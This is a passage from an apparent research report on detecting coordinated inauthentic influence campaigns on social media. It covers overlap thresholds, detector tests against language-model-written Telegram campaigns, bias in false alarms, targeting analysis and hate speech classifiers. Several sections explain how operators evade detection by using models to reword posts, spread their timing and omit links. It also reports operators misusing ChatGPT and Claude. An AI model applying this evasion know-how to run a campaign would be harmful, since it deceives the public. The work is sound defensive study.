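N is the number of accounts in the data, and n is the number that shared the post. If there are 100,000 accounts, a post that half of them shared gets a weight of 0.7, while a post that 20 shared gets 8.5.

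The number of pairs matters too. Suppose 10,000 accounts each share 20 posts chosen at random from 1,000. Any two accounts have about a 6 per cent chance of sharing at least two of the same posts. But 10,000 accounts form 50 million pairs, so nearly 3 million pairs would overlap this much by chance. If the investigator requires eight posts in common, which is an overlap of 0.25, probably no pair will qualify by chance.

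### Setting the threshold

Real people don't pick posts at random. Supporters of a party follow the same politicians, read the same papers and share the same things, often within minutes. They can easily overlap more than a careful operator's bots do, as in these invented cases:

| Pair of accounts, 20 posts each | In common | Overlap | Linked at 0.25? | Linked at 0.5? | Linked at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
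| Crude bots | 18 | 0.82 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Party activists | 15 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Careful bots | 10 | 0.33 | Yes | No | No |
| Strangers | 2 | 0.05 | No | No | No |

A threshold of 0.7 excludes the activists but misses the careful bots. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all the bots but also flags the activists. No threshold on this trace separates the careful bots from the activists, so the investigator needs another trace, such as account creation dates or original posts. The activists probably joined in different years and write some posts of their own, while the bots may all have been created in the same week.

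Investigators can also require each account to match several others. Ng mapped only accounts synchronised with at least five other users. Someone may match one stranger by accident but will seldom match five, so this removes many coincidences, though not fan clubs.

Speed alone is weak evidence that accounts are acting together. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how quickly channels on the messaging app Telegram, which are feeds that owners broadcast to subscribers, forwarded one another's posts in the spring and summer of 2025. Half of the forwards came within about two hours of the original post, and one in ten within roughly two minutes. Treating every forward within two minutes as coordinated would therefore flag a great deal of ordinary activity.

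Even a correctly identified cluster shows only that accounts acted together, which people are entitled to do. A trade union may ask its members to post a message at noon, and a thousand of them may post it word for word under their own names. To call a cluster inauthentic, an investigator also needs evidence that the personas are false.

### Earlier methods

In 2016 Stefano Cresci and other researchers introduced "digital DNA", one of the earlier ways to compare accounts as a group. Like TRACE-Bot, it writes an account's activity as a string of letters (here A for an original post, C for a reply and T for a retweet), but it then looks for long stretches that many accounts share. For example, ATTACTTA and CATTACTC both contain ATTACT. If all three letters were equally likely at every step, two eight-letter strings would share a stretch of six only about once in 80 tries. When dozens of accounts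 with strings of hundreds of letters share a long stretch, that is good evidence that one program controls them all.

A matching sequence of actions is weaker evidence of coordination when the accounts do only one thing. Everyone who only retweets produces the same sequence, TTTTTTTT. An operator can also break up the pattern by randomizing each bot's next action.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis summarise several later methods. Fabio Giglietto and colleagues (2020) studied the Italian elections of 2018 and 2019 by looking for groups of pages that posted the same links within a short time. Diogo Pacheco and colleagues (2021) turned such tests into a general framework that builds a network from any unexpectedly similar behaviour. Federico Cinus, Marco Minici, Luca Luceri and Emilio Ferrara (2025) extended detection to several platforms, including Telegram, in the months before the 2024 US election.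 This helps detect an operator who keeps only a few accounts on each platform.

These methods are hard to evaluate because outsiders rarely know which accounts belonged to a campaign. Researchers usually test their methods on accounts that a platform has removed, so a method could score well and still miss all the networks that the platform missed.

*Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026) reports an investigation by European public broadcasters into coordinated activity among at least 17.5 million comments, posted on nine news outlets' Facebook and Instagram accounts between April 2025 and March 2026. Iran attracted more coordinated inauthentic activity than any other topic. But Iran was also one of the biggest stories of that year and presumably drew many genuine comments. To tell whether manipulators favoured the topic, a reader would need to know what share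 of the comments about it were coordinated, as well as how many.

### When every message is different

Most of these methods depend on copying, which language models make unnecessary. Before ChatGPT was released, Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues generated campaigns with GPT-Neo, a small, freely available model, in *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches* (2022). The campaigns evaded a leading detection method that groups similar posts as they appear.

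Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran a much more thorough test in October 2026. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, about a fifth of them on the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They then added invented channels to their copy of the data. Because they knew which channels were fake, they could count every mistake.

Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel, imitating the style of a real channel and responding to that day's headlines. In most campaigns it also wrote four daily posts that pushed a made-up story, such as a claim that a fictitious relief group was diverting aid convoys. The campaigns differed in whether the channels copied, paraphrased or translated the story, and in whether they posted within five minutes or over six hours. The researchers generated each of the 20 designs three times.

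They tried five detectors. The table shows how well each one separated campaign channels from real ones, measured by AUC (0.5 is guessing).

| What links two channels | Easier campaign | Harder campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Copied posts: 1.00 | Paraphrased posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| Same web link within an hour | Shared link: 1.00 | No link: no better than guessing |
| Posts in the same two minutes | Posting within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Posting over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
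| Similar wording within six hours | Paraphrases with distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without names: 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning within six hours | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

The first three detectors work almost perfectly against a careless operator, but they don't work against one who rewords posts, varies their timing and leaves out links, all of which is easy with a language model.

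The last detector compares the meanings of posts, so rewording a claim does not hide a campaign that keeps repeating it. It uses a program that turns each post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts that have similar meanings. The program handles several languages, and the detector found campaigns that mixed English and Russian as easily as those in one language.

Posting the claim less often works better. Although an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94 sounds respectable, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would on average have found one campaign channel or none. The scoring formula helps to explain why:

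tie between two channels = matching pairs of posts / √(posts by the first × posts by the second)

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. The division is necessary because large news channels cover the same events and so have many matching posts. In early tests without the division, these news channels ranked above the campaigns.

A channel in a loud campaign writes 14 posts a day, 4 of them for the campaign. If each of these 4 matches one post in each of the other campaign channels, and nothing else matches, every tie is 4/14, or 0.29, and the channel's score is 1.43. A channel in a quiet campaign writes 11 posts a day, 1 of them for the campaign, so its ties are 1/11, or 0.09, and its score is 0.45. Among real channels in one week of July 2025, the median score was 0.14, but a tenth scored above 0.44. Channels in the quiet campaign therefore score about the same as the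 most similar tenth of real channels. These scores are estimates, because some paraphrases won't match and some ordinary posts will, but they agree with the results.

### Who gets caught by mistake

The analyst could lower the threshold until the detector finds four-fifths of the campaign channels. For the hardest campaign, in which each channel restated a vague claim once a day in its own voice, that threshold also flags 16.6 per cent of the real channels. Among 195 real channels, that would be about 32 false alarms for 8 correct detections.

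The false alarms were also uneven across groups. The detector flagged 30 per cent of channels with an alternative view of geopolitics and 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran, but only 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. During the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, the detector based on wording wrongly flagged 62.5 per cent of the Israeli channels and 8 per cent of the Palestinian and Arab ones.

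The exact percentages mean little, because there were only eight Israeli channels (62.5 per cent is five of them) and the researchers assigned the political labels themselves. But their explanation is convincing that the detectors tend to flag channels that relay the same news agencies or repeat the same official line. Some of those channels may well coordinate, while others only share sources. An investigator who published the list of flagged channels would accuse some political communities far more often than others.

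The test was harder than real life in that the detectors saw only public posts, while an investigator would normally check more. But it was also easier, because the campaign channels were only two weeks old, and real operators often use older accounts and change tactics when platforms catch them.

### Adding up weak evidence from many posts

Detectors of AI writing often misjudge short posts, as in the fox8 case. But *Lost in Transformation* (Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) shows that an unreliable detector can still reveal a campaign if enough artificial posts appear at once.

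Suppose a detector recognises 60 per cent of AI-written posts but also flags 5 per cent of posts by people. In a normal hour with 1,000 human posts, it flags about 50, though the number usually varies between 36 and 64. If a campaign adds 100 posts in one hour, the detector flags about 110, and the campaign is obvious. Yet almost half of the flagged posts come from people, so the analyst still can't say which accounts took part. If the campaign's operator spreads the same 100 posts over a day, the detector flags only two or three extra posts an hour, which nobody would notice.

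Grimme (2026) develops the idea further in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, a PLOS ONE study published in November that looks for "micro-campaigns", small bursts of coordinated AI-written posts. Grimme had GPT write messages, placed them in real streams of posts, and compared how well several detectors found them. The best was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that researchers often train to classify text. Grimme then grouped its classifications of individual messages into clusters by time, user and topic. A cluster might be a few users who all start posting apparently artificial text about a new topic on the same afternoon.

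The method recovered the clear patterns in the artificial campaigns. When Grimme applied it to real posts about the 2024 US presidential election, it found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics.

The result for the artificial campaigns is stronger than the election result, because Grimme knew where the artificial campaigns were, and nobody has a list of campaigns for the election. More people were using chatbots during 2024, and some of them surely used one to polish a post about a debate they had just watched. If thousands did so on the same evening, about the same candidates, their posts could look like a micro-campaign. The election result is a good reason to examine the clusters, but it doesn't establish how many of them were inauthentic.

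*Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), an earlier paper by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, also analyses sets of messages instead of single texts. It combines four signals: similar meaning, repeated rhetoric, a narrow vocabulary and synchronised timing. An operator can disguise any one of them, but disguising all four takes more work. The signals also occur together when real people repeat a slogan after an attack, so a set of messages that shows all four needs the same checks as any other cluster.

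### Whether behaviour still gives campaigns away

In August 2026 Meta concluded that "behavioral detection approaches remain effective" against influence operations that use AI. Meta can also use sign-ins, devices, network addresses and ad payments, which may explain why its conclusion seems to contradict the Telegram results. This data can link accounts even when a language model writes a different comment for each one, because the model doesn't by itself give each account a separate phone.

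Some operators try to hide the links between their accounts. One Iranian network, aimed at Nigeria, South Africa and other African countries, used clean devices and disguised its internet addresses so that its accounts would have as little as possible in common. Another, aimed mainly at Azerbaijan, gave each of its invented news brands separate operators and devices. Meta caught both networks but doesn't say which signals it used to find them.

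The French advertising agency made a simpler mistake with its network of fake news outlets, which focused on the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic noticed nearly identical articles on the sites, all published within three minutes of each other. If five independent newsrooms each published an article at a random moment in the same hour, the chance that all five would appear within three minutes of each other is about 3 in 100,000.

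However, local papers that automatically reprint the same wire report would also publish identical articles within minutes of each other, so the timing is only a reason to find out who owns the sites. The agency could also have avoided this pattern by delaying each article by a random number of hours.

Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to avoid such slips by varying their rhythm as well as their wording. Meta partly agrees. It thinks defenders' current advantage is "likely not indefinite" and expects scale and speed of adaptation to matter more than content quality. It also reports that the operators of Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent influence campaign, have added a range of smaller, different campaigns to their single large one. Smaller groups leave fewer similarities to find. On Telegram, the detector based on wording dropped to an AUC of 0.63 for a campaign of five channels.

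Meta's judgement is credible for the operations it has seen, but it applies to investigators who have Meta's data. For outsiders who have only the posts, the Telegram test supports the pessimists, at least when the people running a campaign are patient.

### Testing detectors on simulated crowds

Schroeder and colleagues propose that defenders practise on simulations in which AI agents play both the swarm and the public. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried something similar, using a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to imitate 100 real Telegram channels, each with its own style, topics and usual sources. The simulation was realistic in some respects. Given the real headlines of 13 June 2025, the day the war began, the simulated channels more than doubled their output on the conflict without being told to, though the real channels increased theirs tenfold.

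They then added campaign channels to the simulation, and every detector failed. The detector based on meaning had been perfect on real data for the same kind of campaign, but its AUC in the simulation was about 0.6. To find four-fifths of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones.

The main reason was that one model wrote the posts for the whole simulated public. Its channels posted similar responses to the same headlines, so the median channel's similarity score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the real channels. (Scores can be this high because one post may match many others.) The campaign channels also wrote far more ordinary posts than before, which weakened the signal. Anyone who tests a detector this way should first check that the simulated public is as varied as the real one. If real users come to write most of their posts with a few popular models,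 detectors on actual platforms could face the same problem.

The simulation also produced a less obvious kind of false alarm. The detector flagged many ordinary channels that had repeated the campaign's story in their own words, since they now resembled the campaign. In runs where five ordinary channels followed each campaign channel, between 10 and 15 ordinary channels per run repeated the story. No ordinary channel repeated it in the runs where none followed the campaign.

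Simulated channels may be easier to persuade than real ones. Real people also repeat what they read, so an investigator who relies on similarity alone will mistake a campaign's audience for its members. To tell them apart, the investigator needs to know who posted the story first and what each account was doing before the campaign began.

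## Finding what the accounts promote and to whom

Once investigators have a group of accounts that probably belong together, they can examine what the accounts promote. The operators make some of the material themselves, such as invented news stories or cartoons. The rest comes from real people whose statements suit the operators, and the accounts only have to repeat it.

### Repeating real people

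Suppose a retired engineer in Ohio writes that her electricity bill has doubled, and 12 neighbours retweet her post. Fifty fake accounts then retweet it too. The post now shows 62 retweets, so readers may take it more seriously, and ranking software that favours widely shared posts may show it to more people. Some of them will pass it on for their own reasons.

A fact-checker would find little to correct in the engineer's post, since the bill may really have doubled and she means what she wrote. The share count gives the false impression that 62 people cared enough to share it. The platform can end this deception by removing the fifty accounts, but removing the post would punish the engineer, who did nothing wrong.

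Accurate posts can still mislead. If local papers publish 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable stories about data centres, and the accounts share only the unfavourable ones, their followers get a one-sided view of the coverage even if every post is accurate. An investigator can measure this bias by comparing the stories the accounts shared with all the stories they could have shared. Real campaigners are also selective, so a one-sided selection shows what an account promotes but not whether it is fake.

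Investigators separate the two kinds of material by looking for the earliest copy of each text, link and picture and checking whether its author belongs to the network. This is easy for retweets, because the platform names the original author.

Operators may also try to get a real person to produce the content they want. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people, probably in China, who posed as Chinese immigrants to the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. They had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber encouraging a former Chinese police officer to talk about the failures of American policy. Any resulting video would have contained a real person's opinions, but viewers couldn't have known that some of the encouragement came from invented fans.

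### The campaign against American data centres

The same operators also ran a campaign that OpenAI calls "Data Center Bandwagon". They probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, for short English comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Much of this material was about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power suppliers in advance to be available.

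The campaign combined both kinds of material. The operators based some comic strips on reporting from a real regional newspaper, and accounts on X posted the comments and pictures next to links to real news stories. A typical post might therefore pair an accurate article with a complaint from a fictitious American.

Of the roughly 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts that X announced in August 2026, only about 200, or 0.1 per cent, had posted about American AI and energy policy. Axios' headline, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), suggests a much larger effect than 200 accounts could easily have had. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta asks two questions that X hasn't answered: what the other 199,800 accounts were doing, and whether the 200 formed a campaign or just covered one topic in a larger spam operation.

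Darren Linvill of Clemson University traced the 59 accounts with no engagement by searching an archive of suspended accounts for #capacityauction, a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. According to Stan, Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and the accounts had posted only two or three times each before X suspended them. OpenAI had listed the same obscure hashtag in June, so X and OpenAI were probably describing the same operation.

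Others among the 200 may have used different hashtags and done better, but OpenAI also found no sign that the campaign had spread much beyond its own accounts. X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views by the start of September.

Such failures are common. In 2022 Twitter gave researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. DiResta reports that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84 per cent, received no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements, however, so a campaign may occasionally succeed even if most of its posts fail.

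Americans had their own reasons to oppose data centres. Axios cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61 per cent opposed new ones in their area, 12 points more than in February and March. The posts Linvill found came before both surveys and had almost no audience, so they are a poor explanation for the increase.

OpenAI and X, the two companies that exposed the campaign, both benefit if opposition to data centres looks foreign, because OpenAI and the AI businesses of X's owner, Elon Musk, depend on data centres. This is a good reason to want independent access to the data, though OpenAI also said that the campaign apparently didn't shift opinion, which goes against that interest.

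Some foreign accounts with similar messages had larger audiences. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes "Indiana Life", a Facebook page run from Bangladesh that had 44,000 followers and repeatedly warned that data centres would harm the state. A similar page, "Kansas Life", also came from Bangladesh. The names misled readers about who was posting, but the location doesn't connect the pages to China. The owner may simply have discovered that local anger attracts clicks.

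### Measuring whom the accounts address

OpenAI could read the operators' instructions to ChatGPT, which revealed the audience they wanted. Outsiders have to infer it from whom the accounts contact. They can start by counting how many replies and mentions each user received from suspected bots and how many from people. They then estimate how many the user would have received if the bots had distributed their attention as people did:

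expected from bots = all messages from bots × (messages this user got from people / all messages from people)

Suppose people sent 100,000 replies and mentions during a referendum, and bots sent 10,000. Three of the recipients might look like this:

| Recipient | From people | Expected from bots | Received from bots | Received / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party leader | 5,000 | 500 | 520 | 1.04 |
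| Footballer | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Local journalist | 400 | 40 | 400 | 10 |

The party leader received the most messages from bots, but only about as many as the leader's popularity would predict. The journalist received fewer, but ten times as many as expected, so the bots seem to have singled out the journalist.

The next step is to check whether chance could explain the result. The investigator leaves every message in place, shuffles the labels "bot" and "human" among the accounts, and counts again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often a random set of accounts would have sent the journalist 400 messages.

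The shuffle should reassign the labels of accounts rather than of individual messages, because one account may have sent 360 of the 400 messages. If a tenth of all accounts are bots, that account will be labelled a bot in about a tenth of the shuffles, so the high count won't look very unusual. Labels should also be shuffled only among accounts that are about equally active, since bots may simply post more than people do.

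The timing of replies gives further evidence of whom bots target. Bots that reply to a journalist's post before anyone else has noticed it can't have found it because it was popular, but bots that arrive an hour after it became popular may have.

Investigators should also count replies, mentions and retweets separately, because they reach different people. A retweet reaches few real people if the retweeter's followers are fake, while a reply can still reach people who are reading the original post. Clemson University's *digital yard signs* describes a network on X that only posted replies. Its accounts averaged 23.8 followers, most of them apparently fake, yet a typical post received several dozen views. A reply to a politician may therefore be aimed at the politician's readers.

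Comparing a target with other recipients can weaken seemingly strong evidence of political targeting. In *Investigating Coordinated 'Social' Targeting of High-Profile Twitter Accounts*, Heidenreich, Mujib and Williams (2020) recorded the follower counts of prominent users about once a second. Donald Trump's count jumped and immediately returned to its old level about 608 times a day. Heidenreich and colleagues suspected that networks of accounts kept following and unfollowing him.

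But NASA had 505 such spikes a day and the singer Ariana Grande had 526, so the pattern wasn't specific to politics. Heidenreich and colleagues also considered whether Twitter's mass deletions could be the cause, but reached no conclusion about the mechanism or the intent.

### Why bots gather around hubs anyway

Bots that share whatever is popular will gather around hubs without targeting anyone, and this may have happened in Catalonia. Ranking software can cause even bots that ignore popularity to gather around hubs.

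Suppose the software shows an account 1,000 posts a day, of which 300 come from ten hubs and 700 from thousands of other users. The account retweets every fiftieth post, whoever wrote it, so each day it retweets the hubs about six times and everyone else about 14 times. A hundred such accounts give each hub about 60 retweets a day, while most other users get one or none. The same thing happens if a bot searches for a hashtag and the search lists popular posts first.

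The comparison with people in the previous example allows for this if the bots and the people saw similar posts, but they may not have. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* describes an experiment with neutral test accounts called drifters. Drifters in partisan surroundings ended up following accounts that looked more like bots than those followed by centrist drifters. Someone can therefore meet more bots than average because of their part of the network, even if no operator has targeted them.

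Bots may also mostly reach people who already agree with them. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* estimates that each bot promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory had less impact than other bots, probably because many of its followers were on the same side.

The hubs themselves sometimes look automated. In *The footprint of campaign strategies in Farsi Twitter*, a study of Iran's 2021 presidential election, the most retweeted 1 per cent of accounts had average automation scores of 0.81 in one camp and 0.78 in the other. If those scores are right, a bot that contacts a hub there is probably contacting another bot. Some of these hubs may be newspapers' feeds, so an investigator should identify the hubs before interpreting contact with them.

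### Early boosts and messages to famous users

A stronger case for targeting comes from a US study, *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018), which collected 13.6 million tweets that linked to articles from 120 unreliable websites between May 2016 and March 2017. A sample of the accounts was judged with Botometer, so the doubts about Botometer's false alarms apply here too. It labelled 6 per cent of the accounts as bots, and these had posted 31 per cent of the tweets.

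To study timing, Shao and colleagues took the 1,000 articles that spread most widely and looked at who shared them during the first hour. Accounts that were likely bots were most common in the first few seconds. The researchers conjecture that this early activity showed the articles to many users and so helped the articles go viral.

The bots' early activity is well documented, but its effect is less clear. Software can post a link the moment an article appears, so bots would probably be early with every article. Most articles from these sites went almost unnoticed, and if bots shared those just as quickly, early sharing can't explain why the others succeeded. A better test would compare bot sharing in the first minute for successful and unsuccessful articles from the same site.

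Shao and colleagues also examined tweets that linked to one of these 1,000 articles and mentioned or replied to another user. The accounts with the highest bot scores addressed users with more followers than the other accounts did. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, each linking to the same false claim about millions of illegal votes.

This is better evidence than the Catalan correlation because it compares likely bots and likely humans that shared the same popular articles, and because mentioning someone is a more specific choice than retweeting whatever is popular. Shao and colleagues suggest, as "a possible explanation", that the operators hoped famous users would pass the links on. A script might also add Trump's name to every post so that people searching for him would find the posts.

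People retweeted links posted by likely bots almost as often as links posted by other people. In the pre-election retweet network, though, the most influential accounts were unlikely to be bots. Removing those accounts from the data reduced the spread of the articles most, and removing the accounts most likely to be bots was the second-best way to reduce the number of different articles in circulation.

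### Italians surrounded by bots

Bots can also concentrate on making one person look popular. Stella, Cristoforetti and De Domenico (2018; journal version 2019), in *Influence of augmented humans in online interactions during voting events*, studied almost a million tweets about the Italian election of March 2018. They kept only the stronger ties, as in the Catalan study, and looked for people who had at least three interactions and whose contacts were at least half bots. They found 1,010 such people, whom they call "augmented humans" and describe as using bots to increase their own influence.

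The detector had labelled nine of the ten largest hubs as bots, and these were mainly news media and politicians. Someone who regularly retweeted and mentioned two newspapers and one friend could therefore have counted as an augmented human under the definition without using a bot.

Many people would also have contact with at least two bots by chance. Bots made up an average of about 19 per cent of the accounts in the large groups, excluding one unusual group. At that rate, someone with four randomly chosen contacts has a 17 per cent chance of having at least two bots among them. Popular accounts labelled as bots would raise the chance further, because many people have contact with them.

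To check the role of the media, Stella and colleagues removed the two groups built around news outlets, and the overall shares of interactions between people and bots hardly changed. But they don't report a new count of augmented humans, and the politicians labelled as bots presumably stayed in the data.

The most extreme case, an account labelled User01, is much more convincing. It had strong ties to 2,700 bots and only 55 humans. It had fewer than 100 followers, yet one of its posts was the most widely shared in the data. Ordinary contact with newspapers can't explain this, so bots very probably boosted User01. The bots may have belonged to User01, to a supporter or to a company selling retweets.

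In Italy, bots were almost twice as central as humans, roughly the reverse of the Catalan result. The campaigns may have differed, but the two studies also used different detectors, and the results depend heavily on whether a detector labels large newspapers as bots.

### A second look at Catalonia

González-Bailón and De Domenico dealt with this problem by putting such accounts in a separate category. Their 2021 study of the Catalan referendum and the French Yellow Vest protests labelled an account "media" if it behaved like a bot but Twitter had verified it. This group included journalists and public figures as well as news outlets. In the Catalan data it contained 2,958 accounts, less than 1 per cent of the total, while unverified bots made up about 40 per cent.

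Shuffling the three labels among the accounts showed how many retweets each group would receive by chance. The media accounts received far more than that. Unverified bots sent more retweets than chance would predict, but this didn't make them as prominent as the media accounts.

They also tested whether bots had raised the profile of particular news outlets. The rankings of 73 Spanish outlets by web audience and by retweets had little in common. Outlets that ranked higher by retweets than by web audience also had more bots retweeting them, which at first looks like manipulation.

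The association disappeared when they divided the number of bots by the number of all accounts retweeting the outlet. For example, an outlet with 400 bots among 1,000 retweeters has ten times as many bots as one with 40 among 100, but both have a bot share of 40 per cent. The outlets that did well on Twitter had more retweeters, both human and bot, and for most outlets the humans outnumbered the bots.

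This weakens the earlier claim that bots strategically targeted the Catalan hubs. At least for these outlets, the bots seem to have followed what other users did. But the test covered only retweets of news organisations, so it doesn't rule out that bots singled out politicians or activists, or sent hostile replies.

Bots may still have exposed people to inflammatory posts. González-Bailón and De Domenico say humans had a lot of contact with bots because there were so many bots. Their detector may also have made many mistakes, and they warn that its accuracy on new data is uncertain.

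### Targeting by race, religion and royalty

All these tests detect users who received unusual attention. An operator might instead choose an audience by its members' traits, which interaction counts don't show. The Malaysian influence platform that Anthropic disrupted is a clear recent example of a plan to do this.

An Istanbul company used Claude to build a system that combined census figures, election data and millions of voter records. The system profiled voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies and concentrated on race, religion and royalty, three of the most sensitive subjects in the country's politics. It also ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X, an average of fewer than five per constituency.

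Its material was again partly invented and partly borrowed. The operators made up allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations. They also used a model to rewrite genuine Malaysian reporting, which they published under made-up bylines on their fake news site, "Malaysia Pulse". The site republished Russian and Chinese state-aligned articles without attribution. The platform could also promote real people, and Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the prime minister's account.

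Anthropic's evidence of intent is unusually direct because it saw the system being built. There is much less evidence that messages reached the intended voters. A public post on X isn't limited to one constituency, and voter records don't normally list the voter's account. The data may have helped the operators more in deciding what to say than in controlling who saw it. To find out, an investigator would need to match the accounts' replies and mentions to users whose location or community was known, and compare them with replies and mentions by ordinary Malaysian accounts.

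The platform's own dashboard recorded figures in the millions for a senior official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify them. Anthropic found the campaign's material on several platforms but no evidence that it had spread into genuine communities.

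## Measuring hate speech and the groups it reaches

The operators of the Malaysian platform sorted voters by race and religion, but an investigator can't tell from a message's intended audience whether it is hateful or which group it attacks. Researchers have often used sentiment scores in place of a measure of hate, with misleading results.

### Negative, inflammatory and hateful posts

A simple sentiment program adds a point for each positive word in a post and subtracts one for each negative word. It would score these invented posts as follows:

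| Post | Score | Inflammatory? | Hate speech? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The police hurt my grandmother. I'm heartbroken." | −2 | Not by intent | No |
| "The minister is a lying idiot." | −2 | Mildly | No |
| "They think you'll stay at home. Go and show them who owns these streets." | 0 | Yes | No |
| "Our town would be happier and safer without Muslims." | +2 | Yes | Yes |

A post expressing grief over police violence gets the same score as an insult, and the only hateful post gets the most positive score. More advanced programs account for grammar and context, but they still measure how positive or negative a text is, not whether it is hateful.

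Content is inflammatory if it is likely to make its readers angry at someone. That depends on who the readers are, so no list of words can define it. The post about the grandmother might enrage people who had seen the same police charge.

*Bots and online hate during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Uyheng and Carley, 2020) defines hate speech as abusive language that targets a specific group. *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?* (Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra, 2019), which studies religious hatred, also requires that the speech be "intended to incite hate, discrimination, or violence", though intent is hard to judge from a single post.

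Researchers also disagree about which groups can be targets of hate speech. Uyheng and Carley include political identities such as "senator" and "president", so abuse of senators can count as hate in their study. Under a definition limited to traits such as race, religion and sexuality, it would be ordinary political abuse. In Catalonia, much of the negative content that reached Independentists was about the police and the Spanish government. Attacking a government for what it did is not hate speech under either definition, though attacking Spaniards as a people would be.

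One part of a 2026 thesis by Ng still uses crude scoring, counting a tweet as appealing to readers' negativity bias if it contains at least two negative words. One such tweet is about Pfizer's rush to produce a vaccine and expresses no hatred of anyone. Two annotators who labelled a sample for emotional or negative appeals agreed on 69 per cent of tweets, and the automatic rules matched the final labels on 54 per cent.

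### How a hate speech classifier works

The simplest way to measure hate speech is to search for slurs. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) did this in *X under Musk's leadership*, then read 100 of the posts they found and judged only 44 clearly harmful. They next used Perspective, a Google tool that scores a comment's toxicity, meaning how likely it is to be rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. After they removed sexually explicit posts and those with low toxicity scores, 91 of another 100 were harmful. Most of the remaining mistakes were posts that objected to a slur or came from people who had reclaimed a slur once used against them.

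Searching for slurs misses hatred expressed without them, so other classifiers learn from posts that people have labelled. Uyheng and Carley trained one to separate hate speech, offensive speech and regular speech. It uses counts of features such as pronouns, abusive words and words for identities, as well as which features occur together.

The trained classifier labelled 84 per cent of posts correctly, compared with 69 per cent for a simple rule. The rule labels a post as hate if it contains both an abusive word and an identity word, and as offensive if it contains only an abusive word. Shuffling the correct labels at random gave 63 per cent, so these results are less impressive than they look.

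The simple rule would wrongly label "Stop harassing Asian people, you idiots" as hate and the post about a happier town without Muslims as regular speech. A classifier can learn to avoid some of these mistakes, but only if its training examples include similar posts. USC Viterbi's *Human Moderators Can't Stop Online Hate Speech Alone* (2020) describes a classifier that also considers the context of a post.

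Irony is hard to detect because the writer may mean the opposite of the literal words. Albadi and colleagues note that people also disguise abuse as a harmless joke or put it inside a comic picture, where a program that reads only text won't find it. Short posts often lack the context that even a human reader would need to interpret them.

Dialect causes a more systematic error. Hickey and colleagues report that classifiers often mistake the dialects of minority communities for hate. Suppose two communities each write 1,000 posts, 20 of them hateful, and a classifier correctly flags 18 of the 20 in each. If it also flags 2 per cent of the harmless posts in the first community and 10 per cent in the second, it flags about 38 posts in total in the first and 116 in the second. The second community then appears about three times as hateful, although both wrote the same number of hateful posts.

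Hate speech in Arabic is hard to detect because most users write in dialects, in which the same word can have entirely different meanings, and researchers have few language tools even for standard Arabic. Uyheng and Carley's classifier counts Tagalog and Cebuano words as well as English ones, but its 84 per cent accuracy was measured on a general collection of labelled posts, so it may have been less accurate on Philippine tweets about the pandemic.

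### The group attacked and the group addressed

A hateful message may go to a different group from the one it attacks. An operator can send a group hateful messages about its opponents or about the group itself, and would have different reasons for each.

Hate speech against a group's opponents may make the group angrier and less willing to compromise. Its members may also spread the message themselves because it supports what they already believe. Uyheng and Carley cite research in which repeated exposure to hate speech increased prejudice, apparently because people became used to it.

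Attacking the group itself could frighten its members into silence or drive them off the platform. Hickey and colleagues cite studies in which victims of hate reported lower psychological well-being. The operator may also hope for furious replies, which make the group look extreme to its opponents.

A bot's persona can also affect which group a classifier records as the target of hatred. An operator who wants Catalans to hate Spaniards can insult Spaniards, or pose as a Spaniard and insult Catalans. The classifier would record hatred of Spaniards in the first case and of Catalans in the second, although the purpose is the same.

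An investigator should record three things about each hateful message: the group it attacks, the group its recipient belongs to, and the group its author claims to belong to. Suppose a network sends 1,000 replies that attack Muslims, 100 of them to Muslims and 900 to other people. Most of the campaign is aimed at persuading non-Muslims. But if Muslims receive only 5 per cent of ordinary replies, we would expect them to receive 50 of these, so the network has also sent them twice as many as expected.

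### Anti-Muslim messages for hire

Meta's August 2026 report describes one such network, run from Israel. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. About 32,500 accounts followed the Pages and about 248,000 followed the Instagram accounts, although the operators spent only about $100 on advertising. Meta believes the operators worked for several clients.

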